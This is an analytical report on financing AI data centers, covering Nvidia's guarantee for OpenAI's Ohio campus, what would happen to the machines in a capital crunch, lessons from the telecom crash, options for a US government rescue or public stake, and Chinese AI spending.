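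A guarantor pays nothing unless the other party defaults, but it can't withdraw the guarantee when trouble starts. Nvidia has also promised smaller cloud companies $36 billion for computing capacity. Its obligation shrinks as other customers rent that capacity, so it pays most when demand is weak. In a crunch, Nvidia's payments could keep those companies' machines running for a while.

### The Ohio campus

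OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, partly on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, combines all three kinds of promise.

| Party | Part in the project |
|---|---|
| SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary | Builds, owns and operates the data centers, and arranges the borrowing |
| OpenAI | Leases the campus for 20 years and pays the rent |
| Nvidia | Supplies the chips, guarantees part of OpenAI's payments and invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy |
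| SoftBank | Invests in SB Energy and helps build the power supply |

Nvidia (2026) put the power available to the campus's computers at 8 gigawatts when it announced its part in the project in August. The 10 gigawatts often cited for the campus is the capacity of its planned power plants.

*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the cost of the campus's power plant at $33 billion and of its transmission lines at $4.2 billion. According to Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), at least 9.2 gigawatts would come from natural gas, and Japan agreed to provide $33.3 billion under a trade and investment deal with the United States. A state has therefore already agreed to fund part of the project.

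SB Energy had not settled how to pay for the buildings when the partners announced the deal. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that SoftBank and a stock market listing of SB Energy might supply the equity, and that loans and possibly bonds would follow.

The chips would cost more than the buildings. Nvidia estimates in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that filling the first 4.25 gigawatts takes about 1.5 million chips and brings it $150 billion to $200 billion. It expects OpenAI to replace the chips several times over the 20 years. In July Nvidia was considering a separate plan to finance $350 billion of chip purchases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026).

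A chipmaker can back a special-purpose vehicle that sells bonds, buys chips and leases them to a lab. 董 reports that Nvidia and Broadcom have both announced such vehicles. If the lab defaults and the used chips sell for too little to repay the bondholders, the chipmaker covers the difference. Nvidia could then lose money on both the building and the chips if the same lab failed.

### Why Nvidia's guarantee shrank

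In late July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion for the campus. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) explains that lenders could then have relied on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's. The guarantee would have covered the lease and construction debt but not the chips.

By August the reported figure had fallen below $120 billion. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that the new plan covered only about half the capacity and left the rest for later. On August 17, Nvidia signed a guarantee of at most $105 billion, covering 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts, with an option to support the remainder.

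The guarantee shrank mostly because it covers less of the campus. At the original rate per gigawatt, a guarantee for 4.25 gigawatts would have been about $133 billion, which is $117 billion less than the original guarantee. The other $28 billion of the $145 billion reduction comes from guaranteeing less per gigawatt.

Nvidia also had reasons to limit its risk. Alan Howard of the research firm Omdia told Patrizio that the larger guarantee was making Nvidia's investors very nervous, and that bankers usually share such risks among several partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the smaller commitment would help Nvidia bring in outside capital instead of carrying the risk itself. But outside capital would become scarce in a crunch, and nobody has yet guaranteed the second half of the campus.

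### What exists in Ohio so far

Officials broke ground in March 2026, but in mid-November SB Energy was only starting to level a limited area. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that the company had cut the area in its permit application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500, partly to avoid a cultural site, and that the change delayed a federal permit. SB Energy still plans the full 10 gigawatts, some of it on land outside this application. It expects to start building the first 800 megawatts by the end of the year and to open the site in phases from 2028.

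Local officials are preparing for a smaller campus too. Draft terms that Pike County (2026) published on November 18 assume up to 17 buildings. SB Energy would pay $120 million in place of property taxes by September 2029, even if no building were operating, plus $5.4 million a year for each building it had built. Another $300 million would arrive in three parts, as SB Energy secured construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings. The county and SB Energy have not yet agreed on these terms.

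### If OpenAI stopped paying

Nvidia's guarantee would not help much in a crunch that began in 2027. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, construction has nine phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect only when the lease for that phase begins. The first lease should begin in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. If OpenAI failed before then, SB Energy and its lenders would have unfinished buildings, no tenant and probably no payment from Nvidia.

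Suppose instead that OpenAI fails after one phase has opened. The phase cost $15 billion, of which SB Energy's owners put in $3 billion and lenders provided $12 billion. Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value of $12 billion. These figures are illustrative, but the guarantee is close to one-ninth of Nvidia's limit.

If OpenAI stopped paying rent and the best offer from another tenant were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the $5 billion difference. SB Energy could then repay its lenders in full, but its owners would lose their $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays under the guarantee, but a bankrupt OpenAI might repay 20 cents on the dollar, in which case Nvidia would recover $1 billion and lose $4 billion.

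The new tenant pays less for the building than OpenAI had agreed to, and the machines can keep running. With limited exceptions, the tenant must use Nvidia's chips, because the guarantee makes Nvidia the site's exclusive supplier. That rules out companies that want to fill the site with their own chips, and could make it harder to find a tenant.

Nvidia's guarantee on each phase shrinks over the 20-year lease and ends early if OpenAI gives up the lease or earns a satisfactory credit rating. If OpenAI earned that rating in good times and lost it later, lenders might no longer have the guarantee.

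Nvidia could afford even the full $105 billion, which is less than five months of its operating income at the rate it earned in the quarter to July. Losing OpenAI as a customer would hurt Nvidia more, because it hopes to sell OpenAI about $600 billion of computing equipment through 2030.

### What a server earns after its owner fails

A finished data center usually keeps running under a new owner because the construction cost is sunk, and switching the machines off would not recover it. Running them makes sense as long as customers pay more than the cost of power and upkeep.

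Nvidia's figures for Ohio imply that each chip costs about $117,000, including its share of networking and other equipment, and needs 2.8 kilowatts. A rack of 72 chips, which work together as a single server, therefore costs about $8.4 million and draws 204 kilowatts, or about 255 kilowatts with cooling and other losses. The table's rough calculation for one rack uses Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for building costs and an electricity price of 9 cents a kilowatt-hour, close to the average for US industry. It assumes that yearly repairs and staff cost 4 percent of the rack's price, and leaves out interest.

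| Yearly cost of one rack | Amount | Can the owner avoid it by switching off? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking, spread over 5 years | $1.68 million | No |
| Building and power connection, spread over 20 years | $0.17 million | No |
| Electricity | $0.20 million | Yes |
| Repairs and staff | $0.34 million | Yes |

If customers use all 72 chips around the clock, the original owner needs about $3.80 per chip per hour to cover the full cost. A new owner that got the rack for nothing would need only 85 cents. The price of computing could therefore fall by more than three-quarters before it made sense to turn the rack off. If half the hours went unsold, the new owner would need about $1.70 per chip for each hour sold.

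Rental prices have already fallen that far once without emptying data centers. The hourly rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, dropped from as much as $8 in 2023 to about $2 in late 2024, and owners kept renting the chips out.

Core Scientific, a Texas company with large data centers for mining bitcoin, kept mining throughout its bankruptcy. It filed in December 2022 because it could not repay its debts, though its operations still brought in cash. It left bankruptcy in January 2024 and five months later agreed to convert some of its sites for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

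A tenant in financial trouble may still abandon profitable machines, because it can escape the rent even though the building's construction cost is sunk. The landlord must then lower the rent until someone is willing to use the building. That can take months, especially if the chips and the building belong to different creditors.

### Aging chips and unfinished buildings

Rents also fall as better chips arrive. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, the rent for an old rack falls by about 29 percent a year. Starting from $3.80 an hour, it would drop below the 85-cent running cost after about four and a half years. If a crunch halved the rent on the first day, the rent would fall below that cost in less than two and a half years. The rack might stay worth running for longer, because fewer people would be buying new chips that compete with it.

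When power is scarce, an owner may also replace chips that still earn more than they cost to run, because new chips would earn more from the same electricity. Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. SiliconANGLE reports that a Rubin Ultra rack should deliver more than four times as much computing as a current one, though it will also need much more power. A capital crunch would also weaken this pressure to replace working chips.

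An unfinished data center earns no revenue, and its owner should finish it only if the completed building will be worth more than the remaining cost. Suppose a data center costs $15 billion to build but would be worth only $6 billion when finished after a crash. An owner that has spent $5 billion should stop and accept that loss, because finishing would cost another $10 billion. If only $4 billion of work remains, the owner should finish, provided it can borrow the money.

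Builders install the chips last, so a crunch could also leave finished buildings empty. The chips for the first half of the Ohio campus would cost another $150 billion to $200 billion, and OpenAI might not be able to raise that much even if SB Energy completed every building.

### The telecom crash

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies expected demand to grow fast and borrowed money to build their networks, some of it from equipment makers. AI companies are now building data centers in much the same way. When investors lost confidence in telecom, investment by US telecom companies fell from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003.

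Equipment makers' loans to their customers spread the damage. Lucent, then the largest US telecom equipment maker, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. One customer, the wireless company Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent's annual sales fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is also about a quarter of the $424 billion in sales it expects this fiscal year, but Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was.

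Many networks changed hands for a small fraction of what they had cost to build.

| Network | What happened | Who took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing | Bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt | Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned company, which bought 61.5 percent for $250 million in 2003 |
| WorldCom | Bankrupt in July 2002 with $41 billion of debt, after a huge accounting fraud | Its creditors, under the name MCI, then Verizon for about $8.5 billion in 2006 |
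| FLAG Telecom | Bankrupt in April 2002 | Reliance, an Indian company, for about $200 million |
| Tyco's undersea cables | Sold after costing more than $3 billion to build | VSNL, another Indian company, for $130 million |

Global Crossing and WorldCom kept carrying traffic while they were bankrupt. The crash wiped out shareholders and cost lenders most of their money, but the cables were worth running, and stronger companies, one of them state-owned, took them over.

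Estimates at the time put the share of US long-distance fiber in use at around 5 percent or less. This overstates the waste, because digging the trench cost far more than the glass, so companies laid many spare strands at once. New equipment also let each strand carry many signals in different colors of light, so fewer strands were needed. On the busiest routes, wholesale bandwidth prices fell by around 90 percent within a few years. Internet traffic kept growing, and cheap capacity later helped video services such as YouTube.

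The crash hurt the development of new technology much more than it hurt the existing network, which stayed busy. Around 2001, equipment makers had nearly finished systems that could send 40 gigabits a second over each color of light, four times the previous standard. Phone companies already had more capacity than they could use, so these systems did not sell in large numbers until the second half of the decade. Meanwhile, Lucent cut most of its workforce and shrank Bell Labs, its research division.

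AI research is harder to stop than telecom research was, because researchers need AI chips to train the next model and test new ideas, and a glut would leave chips to spare. Spare fiber did nothing to help Lucent's engineers design better lasers. A glut of computing would make AI research cheaper even as it reduced the reward for building more computing capacity.

### Fiber lasts longer than chips

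Optical fiber can last 25 years or more, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A buyer who picked up unused fiber in 2002 could wait several years for demand to catch up and still own a valuable network. The owner of AI chips can't wait that long, because they lose their value sooner. In 2025 the largest technology companies spread the cost of their servers over roughly five or six years, and by the earlier calculation, a rack may not be worth running even that long.

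Training also becomes harder as chips age and break down. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, and more than half came from faults in the chips or their memory. One failure can halt a large training run, because all the chips depend on each other's results. If a chip fails while serving customers, the company can send their requests to another machine. Older chips are therefore better suited to serving customers than to training frontier models.

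The building and its power connection are the parts of a data center most like fiber. They make up about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, and chips and other computing equipment make up the rest. A crash in 2027 could leave behind cheap buildings with power connections that AI companies would still be using in the 2040s, but most of the money would have gone into chips that would be nearly worthless by 2032.

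### Training models or serving customers

The contracts specify who pays for the machines but usually don't restrict how the tenant uses them. A lab short of cash would first use them to serve customers, who pay immediately, and train new models mostly on the chips left idle.

If the lab failed, a landlord or lender would take over the site. Neither has researchers of its own, so the chips would go to whoever paid the most rent. That might be a company with many ordinary AI users, but it could also be Google DeepMind, Meta or another lab that still had money.

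The price of computing time could be very low. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio would hold about 280,000 chips. Using all of them for three months would cost about $2.3 billion at the full price of $3.80 per chip per hour, but only about $530 million at the running cost. An owner would want to charge more than the running cost, and the training lab would still have to pay for staff and experiments. Even so, a well-funded lab might train a very large model for less than it would have cost during the boom.

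Commitments can therefore keep frontier training going for a few years, as long as one capable lab can pay for power, upkeep and researchers. They do much less to keep the frontier advancing at the pace of the boom, because existing contracts cover only machines already on order and every later generation of chips would need new money. The telecom companies had enough fiber to go without new investment for years, while AI companies would have to start replacing most of their computing hardware before the end of the decade.

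## The US government as a possible rescuer or owner

If private investors refused to pay for the next generation of chips, the US government could step in, because it can borrow more than any company. It already supports AI through tax breaks, energy loans and defense contracts, and it owns shares in other technology companies. It has not yet covered a frontier lab's losses. How quickly it could do so depends on what an administration can do without a new law.

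### The tools and who controls them

| Tool | Who has to agree | Likely speed | Control over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Congress creates the program and funds its expected losses, then an agency approves each loan | Months under an existing program | Conditions in the loan contract |
| Share purchase | An agency that already has suitable money, or Congress | Weeks to months | Anything from none to a veto, depending on the deal |
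| Long-term purchase contract | An agency, within its budget | Weeks to a year | The influence of a large customer |
| Defense or energy appropriation | Congress and the president | Up to a year, or weeks in a crisis | Full control of whatever the government builds itself |
| Emergency lending | The Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary | Days | Limits on things like dividends |

If the government guaranteed a loan, it would take on much of the default risk, as Nvidia did for part of the Ohio campus. The borrower could then pay less interest and borrow more against the same assets (White, 2025, *OpenAI Seeks $1T in US Loan Guarantees*).

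Loan guarantees look cheap when Congress votes on them, because US budget rules count only the expected loss. Suppose an agency guarantees $100 billion of data-center loans, with a 20 percent chance of default and an expected recovery of 60 percent after a default. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × $100 billion, or $8 billion, and Congress has to set aside only that amount. But if AI borrowers default, they will probably do so together, so the actual cost would be close to either zero or $40 billion.

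Existing loan programs don't fit AI well. The Energy Department can finance power plants and transmission lines, but not chips. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists a $1 billion federal loan to restart a Three Mile Island reactor that will supply Microsoft's data centers.

The government can also help a company borrow by promising to buy its products. In July 2025 the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, a minimum price for ten years and bought $400 million of its shares. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president finance industries the military needs. A cloud company could similarly borrow against a government promise to buy $5 billion of computing a year. But an agency can normally commit only money that Congress has already appropriated, so a ten-year promise would need special authority.

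The Federal Reserve can act fastest, but Congress restricted its emergency lending after the 2008 financial crisis. The Fed may now lend only through programs open to many companies, and not to insolvent ones, so it could not rescue OpenAI the way it rescued the insurer AIG. It could still help the hyperscalers. In March 2020 the Fed announced that it would buy the bonds of companies with good credit ratings, and the bond market recovered before the Fed had bought any. A similar program would make it easier for Microsoft or Meta to borrow. Labs without a credit rating would benefit only indirectly, through the companies that rent them machines.

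### From Intel to OpenAI's reported 5 percent

In August 2025 the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, for 9.9 percent of its shares. Congress never voted on the purchase. The money came from grants Intel was already due to receive under a chip-subsidy law and a related defense program, and the administration asked for shares in return. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

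The government has more control over US Steel, although it paid nothing. US Steel gave the White House a "golden share" to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The share lets the government veto plant closures and some other business decisions.

The argument over guarantees for AI began in autumn 2025, and Democratic senator Warren (2026) recounted it in a letter to Sam Altman. On October 27, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power-grid equipment.

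The tax credit would have cost the Treasury about $138 billion for 2026 spending if half of the hyperscalers' $790 billion of capex that year had qualified.

On November 5 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the government could provide a "backstop", meaning a guarantee, to help finance data-center chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. According to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout*, Altman said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. The $1 trillion in White's headline is the size of OpenAI's building plans and does not appear in the requests that Warren quotes.

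Altman's denial did not rule out tax credits for data centers or, as Warren pointed out, federal loans for the AI industry as a whole. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised no federal bailout of AI. Later that month he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren asked Sacks about any plans to support AI companies, and he had not replied by late January.

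The discussion moved from guarantees to ownership in June 2026. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been talking to Altman about a stake for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which could pay dividends to American households. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies $2.013 billion for quantum computing in exchange for shares.

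President Donald Trump confirmed the talks on June 5 and called the idea a "partnership". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes pressure from Trump supporters worried about jobs and the power of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, had proposed that week that the government take a 50 percent stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that neither Trump nor Sanders had a clear legal way to secure a public stake.

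In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake in the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the $42.6 billion figure on OpenAI's March valuation and adds that the government would pay nothing. Altman wanted every leading US lab to give up the same share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The proposal was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

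A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). A week later, in his latest public comment on the subject, Altman told an interviewer that there had been "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports about the stake (Smillie, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the White House has since announced an agreement.

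### Sharing profits and covering losses

The reported 5 percent deal would not have brought OpenAI any money, so it would not help in a capital crunch. The table compares it with two deals that would provide money, assuming a lab worth $1 trillion.

| Deal | Cash the lab receives | If the lab's value doubles | If the lab fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab donates 5 percent of its shares | None | The government owns shares worth $100 billion | The shares become worthless, but the government had paid nothing |
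| The government buys $50 billion of new shares | $50 billion | The government gains $50 billion | The government loses $50 billion |
| The government guarantees a $50 billion loan | $50 billion, from lenders | The government earns only a fee | The government loses $30 billion if lenders recover 40 percent |

A donated stake would not give households much either. If OpenAI and Anthropic each donated a 5 percent stake, the fund would hold about $138 billion of shares at their November valuations. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American household about $50. The fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, because neither company pays dividends.

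The stake might matter more for its effect on later decisions. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when it weighed whether to restrict an OpenAI model. The government would also lose money and political credit if it let the company fail, so a donated stake could make a later rescue more likely.

In *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures*, Wilkins and Tucker see public stakes as a way to strengthen democracy. Whether a stake does so depends on its voting rights. A stake like the one in Intel would give the public little say, while a golden share could let the government veto a data-center closure or a sale.

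The government already has power over the labs without owning any shares. Tom's Hardware reports that the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 days before the 5 percent offer became public. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on Anthropic's newest models and lifted them on July 1.

### What the government spends on AI now

Direct federal spending on frontier models is small. The Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, and more than $9 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft. It requested far more for fiscal 2027, including over $50 billion for a group that develops autonomous weapons, but spending on drones and their software doesn't fund the training of frontier models.

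In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI spent about $200 million every two days in 2025.

The Energy Department is closer to frontier computing because it runs the national laboratories, which own some of the world's largest supercomputers. A November 2025 executive order started the department's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The department announced more than $320 million for it that December. It is working with Nvidia and Oracle on Solstice, a planned machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A machine of that size could train a large model, though the department wants it for science.

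Tax breaks are larger than any of these. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* puts federal tax breaks for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla at $51 billion in 2025. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls relief from taxes or other legal duties a "covert" bailout when the relief rescues a failing company, and counts loan guarantees and share purchases among "overt" bailouts.

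AI Now counts tax credits, faster government adoption of AI and help with exports as the start of a bailout. But it defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and the companies receiving this help were not close to collapsing.

Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets report, raises a similar worry about defense money in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026). He argues that after the "backstop" dispute the industry turned to the Pentagon for support that would attract less attention. Contracts of $200 million are too small to rescue a lab, but the same agencies could sign larger ones without a public vote on a bailout.

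### The build-out compared with Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The table compares the most expensive years of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with Big Tech's capex and the current defense budget. It uses a figure of about $32 trillion for US GDP in 2026.

| Spending | Year | Cost at the time | Cost in 2026 dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' capex | 2026 | $790 billion | $790 billion | 2.5% |
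| US national defense | Fiscal 2026 | About $1 trillion | About $1 trillion | 3.1% |
| Manhattan Project | Fiscal 1944 | $0.94 billion | About $18 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo program | Fiscal 1966 | $3.0 billion | About $30 billion | 0.4% |

As a share of the economy, the hyperscalers spend about six times what either program did at its peak. Analysts expect their 2027 capex to reach $1.2 trillion, more than the whole fiscal 2026 defense budget. Some of that money goes abroad, but the US government could hardly take over even the part spent at home without large tax increases or borrowing.

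In a crunch, by the earlier stress test, the hyperscalers could still put about $788 billion of their own cash into capex in 2027. The government would have to supply the other $412 billion needed to keep the boom on schedule. As a share of GDP, that is still more than three times what Apollo took, and it would add about a fifth to a federal deficit of around $1.9 trillion. Congress would have to find a similar sum the next year, and voters would be paying for data centers that many of them oppose.

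### A program the government could afford

Spending the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak would come to about $130 billion a year today. That is more than twice OpenAI's forecast cash shortfall for 2027. It would also pay for more than two gigawatts of data centers a year, at the cost of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt given in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*.

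A frontier program could be much smaller. For example, the government might build a one-gigawatt site for $55 billion over three years and employ 3,000 researchers and engineers at $2 million each.

| Cost | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Construction and chips | 18 |
| Staff | 6 |
| Electricity at 9 cents a kilowatt-hour | 1 |
| Total | 25 |

The total is 2.5 percent of the defense budget and about 0.08 percent of GDP. By the earlier method, a three-month training run on the whole site would account for about $1.6 billion of the site's construction cost.

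One gigawatt is modest for a frontier lab, since OpenAI reported having about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But OpenAI also has to serve hundreds of millions of users, while a government program could use nearly all its chips for training and experiments. The program could keep training large models long after investors had lost interest, but it would not match the boom's rate of progress, which depends on research computing growing several-fold each year.

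The government might find hiring staff harder than paying for chips. OpenAI's stock compensation alone averages $1.5 million per employee, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). The government pays its own scientists a small fraction of that, and on many contracts it won't reimburse more than about $700,000 a year for any one employee. So it would probably buy models or research from an existing lab at a fixed price rather than hire the staff itself.

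A crash would also make data centers cheaper. In the earlier example, a data center that cost $15 billion was worth $6 billion afterwards. At that discount, a gigawatt of capacity would cost about $22 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy expert, wants Congress to prepare for the government to buy data centers after a crash. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now*, he would have agencies buy them from insolvent owners and turn them into a "public cloud". He would also have the government keep funding AI research with a public purpose, such as drug discovery.

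Ramzanali's plan is meant to give the public something useful from a collapse while letting shareholders lose their money. It would also leave the government with a large pool of AI chips, which a later administration could use to train frontier models for the military.

### Security and rivalry with China

The case for a rescue starts with national security. Frontier models have military and intelligence uses, China's government would probably keep supporting its own labs through a crash, and a research team is hard to rebuild once its members leave.

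The closest precedent is Lockheed, then the largest US defense contractor, which nearly went bankrupt in 1971. Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans in a bill that passed the Senate by one vote. Much of Lockheed's trouble came from a civilian airliner, so the government helped finance a commercial project to protect a military supplier. A loan guarantee for a lab that mostly sells chatbots and coding tools would do much the same. Lockheed repaid its loans, and the government made a small profit on fees.

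The Open Markets Institute replies that generative AI is too unreliable to be strategically important. Some of its evidence is out of date, because it cites military tests from 2023 and 2024 and AI time horizons have grown many times longer since then. It also says AI companies have no clear path to profit, but Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the first half of 2026. However, it also cites war games in which commanders relied too much on flawed AI advice, a problem that better models do not necessarily solve.

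The institute's stronger reply is that useful military AI would justify research funding through agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, without a rescue of the whole industry. If OpenAI failed, Google DeepMind and Meta would still train frontier models, and Anthropic probably would too, so rescuing OpenAI would protect its investors more than the country's access to AI. The security argument for a rescue would be much stronger if several labs failed together, or if the survivors refused to work with the military.

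### Would a rescue prevent a recession?

Sacks's recession warning depends partly on how GDP is measured. GDP counts investment but subtracts imports. If a company builds a $10 billion data center with $6 billion of imported equipment, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $4 billion. The Open Markets Institute cites newer estimates that AI added little or nothing to US GDP in 2025. By the same arithmetic, canceled chip orders would hurt Taiwan more than the United States.

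Falling share prices could do more harm. The institute puts the US stock market at more than 210 percent of GDP, so a 20 percent fall would reduce shareholders' wealth by about 42 percent of GDP. If shareholders cut their spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, a common estimate, spending would fall by about 1.3 percent of GDP, enough to cause a mild recession.

But guaranteeing a lab's loans would not bring those share prices back. The institute would let failing companies fail, spend public money on the rest of the economy and change the rules to prevent another bubble. It also rebuts the jobs argument that helped General Motors in 2009. Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors alone did in 2008, and OpenAI employs about 4,000.

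The institute adds that the government might have to repeat a rescue. Airlines received federal help after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and nearly every major one later went bankrupt or merged anyway. AI chips last only a few years, so a lab that still could not cover its costs would soon need public money again.

Letting a lab fail would not necessarily stop its research. The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) opposes a rescue and points out that bankruptcy wipes out the shareholders but leaves the data centers and models. For financial companies, Scherer suggests "speed bankruptcy", in which lenders take over a failed company overnight and it keeps operating. The same process could work for a lab.

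Suppose a lab can't repay $40 billion of debt, so its lenders cancel the debt in exchange for ownership and the lab keeps operating. This works well for a company whose only problem is debt, but a lab in OpenAI's position would still spend more than it earned. Its new owners would have to put in money, cancel computing contracts or sell the lab to a richer buyer.

### Losses that reach insurers and households

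Tech companies do not hold bank deposits, so the failure of one need not spread the way a bank failure does. But some institutions that lend to AI companies do hold people's savings. Scherer told The Capitol Forum that many insurers and pension funds have invested in private credit funds, partly for the high returns on AI projects.

Life insurers may be the weakest point. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) reports that private credit companies own many AI-related assets and that their parent companies often own life insurers. Dayen calls these insurers "dumping grounds for bad loans". If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, usually up to a limit such as $250,000 for an annuity.

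Suppose an insurer owes its customers $20 billion and has $21.5 billion of assets, including $4 billion of data-center loans. If the loans lose half their value, the insurer has $19.5 billion left and is $500 million short. The guaranty funds collect most of the shortfall from other insurers. Many states then let those insurers deduct what they paid from their taxes over several years, so taxpayers cover much of the loss without any vote on a bailout.

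Guaranty funds would pay policyholders, and the AI company that borrowed the $4 billion would get no new money. The funds could not restart lending after a crash, though they might make lending to AI easier during a boom because customers worry less about what their insurer buys.

Electricity customers could also lose money. Scherer warns that if data centers close, power companies may raise other customers' bills to pay for plants and power lines they built for AI. Helping those households, or the banks that serve them, is a separate decision from helping the labs. PERI, an economic research institute at the University of Massachusetts, argues in *No More Bailouts* that regulators should use existing law to close or sell any bank that fails because of AI loans.

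### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. An openly labeled bailout would need votes from Democrats, who have bad memories of the last one. According to The American Prospect, opponents of the 2008 bank rescue outnumbered supporters by 33 percentage points in a Pew poll. Nearly half of the public wrongly believed that Barack Obama, a Democrat, had started it, though his Republican predecessor, George W. Bush, had signed it.

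Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and is in line to lead it. The committee oversees the Federal Reserve and the Defense Production Act, so its chair could question emergency loans and try to restrict the act when it comes up for renewal. Warren's office calls tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, but not when taxpayers carry the risk while executives and investors get rich.

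Democrats might therefore insist on ownership, pay limits or bankruptcy in return for money. The government did much the same with General Motors and Chrysler, which received about $80 billion. It steered both through bankruptcy within weeks and ended up owning about 61 percent of General Motors. Trump and Sanders have both said they like the idea of public ownership of AI companies, so such a deal might pass where a plain guarantee would not.

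In *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, Scherer and a co-author urge the government to rule out bailouts in advance so that investors do not count on them. But one Congress can't bind the next, and in 2008 lawmakers approved $700 billion for the banks within three weeks of the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The House first rejected the plan, then passed it after share prices plunged.

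A narrower program would be easier to pass, because Congress approves a defense policy bill every year with votes from both parties. A few tens of billions of dollars for military AI would not stand out in a defense budget of $1 trillion or more.

The government could also help a failing lab without spending anything, by letting Google or Microsoft buy it. The Open Markets Institute considers such mergers covert bailouts. Regulators have often approved takeovers of failing companies in a crisis, as when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns in 2008 and First Republic in 2023. If Congress refused to pay for a rescue, it could still object to a merger, but it would have little time to stop one.

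## China's state-backed AI effort

The security case for rescuing American labs depends on Chinese labs continuing to work through a crash. They might, because they rely much less on American investors. They are also close to the frontier. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from a Bank of Finland research institute, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind the leading American ones.

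### Who pays

Technology companies pay for most Chinese AI. The credit rating agency Moody's expects the leading ones to raise capex from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026). The top of that range is about a fifth of what the American hyperscalers are spending in 2026. ByteDance, the privately held company behind the Doubao chatbot, is one of the biggest spenders. It plans capex of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

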